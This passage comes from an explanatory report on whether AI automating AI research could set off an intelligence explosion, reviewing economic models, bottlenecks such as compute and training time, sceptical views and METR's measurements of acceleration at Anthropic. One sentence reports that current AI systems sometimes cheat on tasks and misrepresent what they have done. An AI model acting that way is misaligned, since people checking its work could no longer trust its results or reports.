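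The tenfold figure comes from the part of the curve where the equation is least believable. In this model, the pace has always risen tenfold when nine-tenths of the time to infinity has passed. With these numbers, the model reaches infinity after about 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold point. At the tenfold point, efficiency would be doubling about every two weeks, far faster than companies can now train a new model from scratch. The equation is more believable for a milder acceleration, such as the doubling of the pace that it predicts after about nine and a half months with the same numbers.

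The date is also sensitive to the inputs. With β = 1 and the same starting pace, a tenfold acceleration takes about 31 months if *r* is 1.2 and about nine months if *r* is 1.9. The average λ of 1.40 is also a problem, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never got in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either number alone. But the timing depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If λ is 1 and *r* keeps its average value, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17.

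### Why the estimates are weak

Paper counts leave out work done in neighbouring fields. For example, modern language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Counting those fields too would include a lot of research unrelated to language. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

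They tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers since late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. They guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Weighting the two inputs accordingly gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure ignores researchers outside the company, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise *r*.

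The measured *r* may also be too high for a company whose number of chips stays the same. In the period the data cover, companies were adding chips as fast as they were adding researchers, and some methods only pay off in very large training runs, so part of the apparent return to research may be a return to having more chips. Ho and Whitfill show that if compute supplies two-thirds of research input and does not grow, every estimate of *r* falls by a factor of three, to below 1.

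Other errors have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that some earlier analyses used figures for software progress that were too conservative, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. It also faults those analyses for ignoring methods that work only at large scale, which make an explosion look less likely. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would raise *r*.

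The equation comes from economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments to more statistical analysis of old data. For example, a company could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much the budgets affect what they discover.

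The papers also share authors and data, so they are not independent checks on one another. Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, Whitfill is among Cunningham's, and much of the data comes from Epoch AI. Together, the estimates make an *r* above 1 plausible, but they cannot show that *r* is more likely than not to exceed 1 once the supply of chips stops growing.

### A test for partly automated research

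All of this assumes full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. Their answer uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input.

They follow a small improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and acceleration sustains itself if the product of all three is above 1:

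(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

If the product of the three terms is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the effect dies out. The return to research is again *r*, but research effort now includes compute as well as staff. If research is fully automated and labour is proportional to efficiency, the other two terms multiply to 1, so the test is *r* > 1. When AI does only part of the work, those two terms usually multiply to less than 1, so *r* must be higher to pass the test.

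They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has been roughly tripling every year, and so have staff and experimental compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

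Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. An average of 15% a point would have required about a ninefold gain.

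The economists think even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a faster engineer doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because research also needs compute. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which is only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. The calculation also combines a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with another model's score. But a 16-point average would hide any recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

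The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the same paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If the true figure is 2.5-fold and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to about 18%. If it is tenfold, an estimate from Epoch AI, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. It is reasonable to conclude that the loop is not yet sustaining itself, but choosing different published numbers can reverse that conclusion.

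Passing the test would not show how far the acceleration goes. The elasticities can change, and Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits overall progress. The loop also needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms, as in Chalmers's restated argument, so AI's other abilities could lag behind.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

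Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's example, this standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute.

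Efficiency and capability cannot make up for each other. If only efficiency rises, AI needs almost no compute for its own tasks, but research is still held up by the tasks that only people can do. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks raises research output by a factor of about six at most. If only capability rises, AI can take on more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of them. The model therefore has a separate return for each, and progress accelerates without more chips or people only if both returns exceed 1. In the long run, the lower return determines how fast progress is.

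The return on efficiency is a version of *r*. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast efficiency has grown and divides the result by the growth in staff at the leading companies. This gives 1.07, and a figure 7% lower would fall below the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's measure of task length and assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The spread of lengths among METR's 96 test tasks then implies that each time the length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After Tadepalli removes the part of this progress that came from extra compute, the return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold. Relying on test tasks is the weakest step in the paper, because they need a clear end and a checkable answer, and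 the research that people still do may consist largely of work without either.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of runs above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on which estimates were used and how they were weighted. Comparing the rows is more informative. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the runs, so it is the more likely obstacle. Someone who looked only at the rapid growth in the tasks AI can do would be too confident that an explosion is coming.

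In the model, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all five other inputs. None of the runs in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth accelerated, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published figures disagree most about this growth rate. One study of falling prices found that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance was shrinking by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Another, which counted only training improvements that work at any scale, found a gain of about 9% a year.

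Tadepalli leaves out two things that could change the answer in opposite directions. The model doesn't include experimental compute, so a shortage of chips for testing ideas cannot slow progress. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient, although one good choice might save months of work that adding researchers could not.

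## What could slow or stop the loop

An *r* above 1 accelerates progress only while nothing else runs short. AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas on, people to do whatever AI can't, data to learn from, and time for each training run to finish. A shortage of any of these could limit the loop to a modest speed-up.

### Chips for experiments

If AI research needs researchers and chips together, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists call such inputs complements. A taxi firm with ten cars gains almost nothing from hiring a thousand drivers, because a driver without a car can't carry anyone. Workers and machines on a farm are substitutes, because a farmer can bring in a harvest with many workers or a few machines.

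The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company that wants the cheapest mix will then use four times as much compute per employee if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, it won't change the mix. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

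The table shows how much research effort grows when a company gets more AI labour but no more compute. It assumes, for illustration, that the two inputs carry equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | about 250,000 |

With σ at 0.5 and compute carrying half the weight, research effort can at most double. If compute carried a tenth of the weight, research effort could grow up to tenfold. So even if labour and compute are complements, automation could bring a large one-off jump in research effort.

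Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ affects the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, the threshold for *r* stays at 1. If σ is 1, the threshold rises to 2 if compute supplies half of the research input, or 3 if it supplies two-thirds. If σ is below 1, no *r* is high enough while ideas keep getting harder to find, so explosive growth would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

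They collected figures on headcount, wages, chip rental prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They estimated σ from how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff. This assumes that companies chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff and that AI did none of the research before 2025.

Two versions of the calculation give opposite answers. The first counts raw compute. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies bought so much more of it that wages shrank as a share of spending. This happens when two inputs are substitutes, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

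The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Because the models kept growing, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages did. Wages still shrank as a share of spending, so companies were paying more for experiments instead of replacing them with staff, as they would if experiments and staff were complements. The estimate is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for the taxi firm.

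The first version has better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for model size should not change the estimate, and doing so changes it completely. Whitfill and Wu report that both conclusions held in every check they tried, but in one check, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate to 0.89, and a value below 1 indicates complements.

The weakest figure is the compute spent on research. Both estimates of σ use the same ratio for every company and year, taken from one press report that put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in the data, although the second estimate is supposed to show how companies adjust it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development compute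 going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates of σ could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

People who expect an explosion reply that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But this gain comes only once, so to keep the loop accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small models how large ones will behave. Better algorithms alone would not remove the limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-sized training runs in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales and might learn to do it better, though small tests may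 reveal little about what works in the largest models.

Some algorithms are also useful only with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the compute available for training. Beyond that limit, a new algorithm adds nothing until the company gets more chips. They also suggest a more hopeful possible explanation, that recent methods work best at large scale because companies kept adding chips, which gave researchers reason to look for methods that would use them. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for different methods.

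The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether compute would stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheap survey to learn more. It would ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling only the researchers would speed up progress nearly as much as doubling both, compute is not the main constraint.

A company could also buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economic loop in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This route depends on the physical world much more than a software-only loop does. Local opposition helped to cancel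 at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Tasks that only people can do

If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person still does the rest at the old speed, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. A project that took 100 days would take ten. In general, the maximum speed-up is 1 divided by the share of the original time spent on the work the person still does. The last column of the table shows the result if AI makes its part of the work ten times faster instead of instant.

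| Share of the work AI can do | Speed-up if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 9.9 |

Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, identifies three things that determine how much AI can accelerate a research field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. The first two are the rows and columns of the table. The table assumes that every part of the job has to be done in full, which makes bottlenecks as strong as possible. In practice, researchers can often do more of the work that AI has made easy and less of the rest, for example by running many rough analyses instead of thinking hard about which one to run. That is why, under Tadepalli's milder assumption, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks could raise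 research output about sixfold instead of twofold.

The table shows shares of working time, not shares of output. If programming takes up 30% of the time on a research project, AI that writes all of the code instantly makes the project only about 1.4 times faster. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work roughly by job. Research engineers write code, run experiments and fix bugs, and AI appears to help most with their tasks. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Somebody must also check the AI's work, because current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, according to Chan and colleagues.

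The main reply is that the share of work left to people will shrink. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. If people still do 10% of the work and that share halves every six months, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 80 times within a year and a half. But if AI never manages the last 2%, the speed-up can't exceed 50 times.

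This reply is sound, but the disagreement then becomes about how fast automation will advance, and the last tasks may well be the hardest to automate. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow the rest. Even so, the arithmetic is less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion than it first appears. A tenfold speed-up would fit a year of progress into about five weeks, so 90% automation could be enough if AI were fast and nothing else ran short.

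Something similar can happen inside the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute that process needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. With such limits, progress would come in the "growth spurts" they predict, and a spurt could look like the start of an explosion while it lasted.

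### Data and answers that a computer can check

Language models first learn from huge amounts of text. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Experts can also write training examples, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system that is better than they are.

AI companies have partly got around this by letting models learn from their own attempts. The model tries a problem many times, software checks each answer, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. This requires problems with checkable answers, which AI can help produce. An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop described by Toner and colleagues that he had used AI to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

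This method suits mathematics unusually well because software can check a proof line by line. Chan and colleagues name mathematics and programming as fields where recent progress has relied on the method. They write that advances in biology may depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. A new drug, for example, may need years of trials before anyone knows whether it works.

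The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, treats AI's progress in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers as a preview of what will happen in AI research. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. He thinks that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

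The argument from mathematics supports the first of these two predictions much better than the second. Much of AI research is easy to check. If an agent rewrites a program to run faster, a timer shows whether it succeeded. Other parts are harder to check, because testing an idea that helps only in the largest models requires a very large training run. Such runs take a lot of compute and time, so automating the easy checks would leave those bottlenecks in place.

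Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so the second prediction needs its own evidence. AI could become better and better at making AI software efficient without getting much better at, say, running a hospital. There would then be breakthroughs in mathematics, programming and other easily checked work, but slow progress in messier fields.

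A narrow acceleration could still spread to other fields. The same economists suggest that an AI trying only to improve its benchmark scores might discover a way of learning from very few examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. Nobody knows how likely that is. AI systems built for one kind of task have sometimes proved useful for others, but even a method that learns faster would need some data, which can take months or years to collect in medicine or farming.

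### Training runs that take months

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement required training a new model, the loop could run at most four times a year, however many researchers worked on it. Toby Ord showed that this would rule out a finite-time singularity, though not an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense. If each three-month run brought as much progress as a year does now, AI would advance four times as fast.

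Companies can shorten the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again, which Chan and colleagues suggest as a possible way around the limit. They can also use more efficient methods to reach a given level of capability sooner. If efficiency rises tenfold, a run that took 90 days takes nine on the same chips. But a company that uses the whole gain to finish early gets a model no more capable than the last one. To get a better model, it needs a larger effective training run, which takes more than nine days.

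Experiments also take time, and researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next. Adding researchers does not shorten this sequence, although better researchers might need fewer steps. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back AI progress. Of all the limits, this one is the most likely to prevent progress from speeding up within days, but one of the least likely to do so over a few years.

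### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam is a science-fiction writer and futurist who predicted early on that solar power would become cheap. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps improve AI and expects very rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology. But he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

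He also argues that AI's contribution, despite impressive figures, has sharply diminishing returns, and that real research is harder than the benchmarks on which AI does well. Progress requires exponentially more resources to continue at the same pace, and he sees no sign that it is accelerating out of control. Better AI may even be needed to maintain the current pace.

AI could be very useful to researchers without accelerating progress if growth in staff and compute slowed at the same time. Companies have recently been tripling their staff and experimental compute each year. Suppose they could only double them. AI would then have to make research about 1.5 times as productive every year just to maintain the same pace. Researchers would feel much faster, but the models would improve no faster than before. A steady pace is therefore only weak evidence that AI contributes little.

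Naam's estimate uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues but is more pessimistic than their rough calculation. Their figure of 9% implies that the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger to reach the 15% threshold. Using the smaller productivity gains from METR's survey instead of those Anthropic staff reported raises that to about 3.5 to 7 times, which overlaps with Naam's range. The size of the shortfall therefore depends heavily on which self-reported gains one believes.

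A calculation based on recent gains measures a loop in which people still do much of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues cite the same economists to argue that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Naam has a good case that an explosion had not started by September 2026, but a weaker one about what would happen after full automation. He admits that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data are needed.

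Better data might not end the disagreement. At the workshop Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Their predictions followed from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each group could interpret the same new evidence to fit its own view. For example, if AI writes a growing share of code, one group would see a step towards full automation, while the other may see something like the change from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers more productive without setting off an intelligence explosion.

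### AI as a normal technology

The best-known sceptical account of AI's future is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change the world through the same slow process as earlier inventions, and that people can remain in control of it. "Normal" doesn't mean unimportant here, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

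Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices designed around a central steam engine. Hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm adopt new tools especially slowly. On this view, a sudden improvement in AI methods would still take decades to transform the economy.

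They also doubt that more research necessarily speeds up progress. AI researchers have often concentrated on fashionable ideas and neglected others, including neural networks, which most of the field ignored for long periods before they became the basis of modern AI. Automation could make this worse, because a million copies of one model may share the same biases and blind spots and so add less variety than a million different people.

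Their account of slow adoption is much more convincing for the economy than for AI research, because AI companies don't have to wait for customers to reorganise. Toner and colleagues report that these companies often use new models internally before releasing them, know the models' strengths and weaknesses, and adapt them to AI research. The loop could therefore speed up inside a few companies while most workplaces changed slowly.

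Even Patel partly agrees with the sceptics about how useful AI is in ordinary work. One reader objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He called it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

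The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, increasingly doubts that AI safety discussions should centre on whether an intelligence explosion will happen (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). He is agnostic about that question, but expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects even without an explosion. If he is right, the bottlenecks may determine how long people have to prepare for superhuman AI, but not whether they need to.

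## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The claim that AI is speeding up AI research can mean any of four things: AI is writing more of the code, researchers are working faster, models are improving faster, or the acceleration has become strong enough to sustain itself. A large change in one can come with only a small change in the next. If AI writes all of a company's code but its researchers have to wait for chips, its models improve hardly any faster. Even if models start improving twice as fast, the pace may stay there instead of rising further.

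Most of the public figures describe Anthropic, which opened some of its internal records to METR in 2026.

### How much of the work AI does

By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its own software, Tom's Hardware reported. The company's staff were merging about eight times as much code per person as they had before AI agents.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed. An engineer who has AI write all their code but spends all the saved time checking it is no faster. The volume of code is a better measure, but Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

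Anthropic also tests how well Claude does engineering work. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also has each new model speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If the program still does the same calculation on the same chip, the original must have used less than 2% of the chip's capacity. Better-optimised code has less room to improve, so the result does not mean Claude could make Anthropic's largest training runs 52 times as fast.

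A more ambitious measure is the share of research and development that AI leads. Anthropic put this at 26% in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from 1% in March. The share doubled more than four times in five months, but two more doublings would take it past 100%. Its direct effect on speed is also modest. If that work once took 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, the whole job gets done about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

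OpenAI published its own measurements in September 2026, including how much its researchers spend on AI. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, reports that spending for a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in five weeks, reaching $7,500 a day in mid-August. Spending shows how heavily researchers use AI, but not how much they gain from it. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), separates inputs, such as the use of agents, from outputs, such as experiments and lines of code changed.

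### How much faster researchers work

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a fourfold speed-up as one where the company would be equally happy with its present AI tools or with no AI and technical staff who could fit four hours of work into every hour. The extra speed would have to apply to everything the staff do, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered it very unlikely that Claude met this standard, although Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain.

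Self-reported gains have since risen further. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in October 2026 in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average was about 12 times. Answers also depend heavily on whether people are asked about speed or value. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

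The best reason to distrust self-reported speed-ups is a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. METR (2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers estimated that AI had sped them up by about 20%.

The trial provides little evidence about today's AI. METR described it as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, and had problems when it tried to repeat the experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the second experiment began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but many people declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, and it couldn't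 reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so it probably underestimated the speedup.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

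### An estimate from the amount of code

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speed-up without relying on self-reports. Kwa started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and estimated how much more research that would produce. Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, and AI helps them with nothing else. The simplest model, known as Cobb–Douglas, multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power equal to its share of the work:

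researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This model sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, between coding and other research work at 1. The real value is unknown, but the result hardly depends on it.

| σ | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers shift their time to the other work once coding gets easy, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for total code to rise eightfold. If the two kinds of work are substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour produces the same amount of code. At an eightfold increase, these effects almost cancel out.

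The eightfold increase in code may overstate the gain, because AI may need more lines to do the same thing. That seems to have happened in the 2025 trial, where developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a rough central figure of 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. Kwa then gets a researcher speed-up of about 1.8 to 2.1, using a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Researchers may also write programs that they would never have bothered to write by hand, or spend extra time coding because it has become fun.

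On the other hand, AI surely helps with some work besides coding. If it made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's own central figure, for coding agents alone, is about 2.5.

The overall speed-up is smaller because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, to convert the 2.8-fold labour speed-up into an overall speed-up of about 1.8. Researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. So an eightfold increase in code can be consistent with research that is less than twice as fast.

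None of these calculations measures research judgement. In a 2026 study using "shadow evaluations", researchers assessed AI-written answers to their own research questions and rejected them. Researchers know their own questions unusually well, but they may also prefer their own way of answering them. The result is evidence that AI cannot yet replace these researchers. It is weaker evidence about speed, because an AI that gives unacceptable final answers can still write code and run experiments. Anthropic made a similar distinction in April 2026, when it said that AI was accelerating engineering more than research judgement.

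### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to try those models.

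METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the team agreed.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the index has been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

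The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration never happened. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look more impressive.

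Another possibility is a single jump in 2026, when Anthropic introduced a new line of models, Mythos. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that the Mythos models were a step up from an otherwise unchanged trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay found that an intermediate explanation, a jump at Mythos followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, also matched METR's graph quite well. With so few models, the graph alone isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from a steady doubling of the pace.

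METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the proportion. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Staff also told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though they saw early signs that this might change.

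### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions make it hard to know how much weight the doubling deserves. METR based its conclusion on more than the index, so the public case is weaker than the one its staff saw. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too, so publishing it might not settle the question.

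METR had some independence. Anthropic invited it in, but METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access and tokens (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety.

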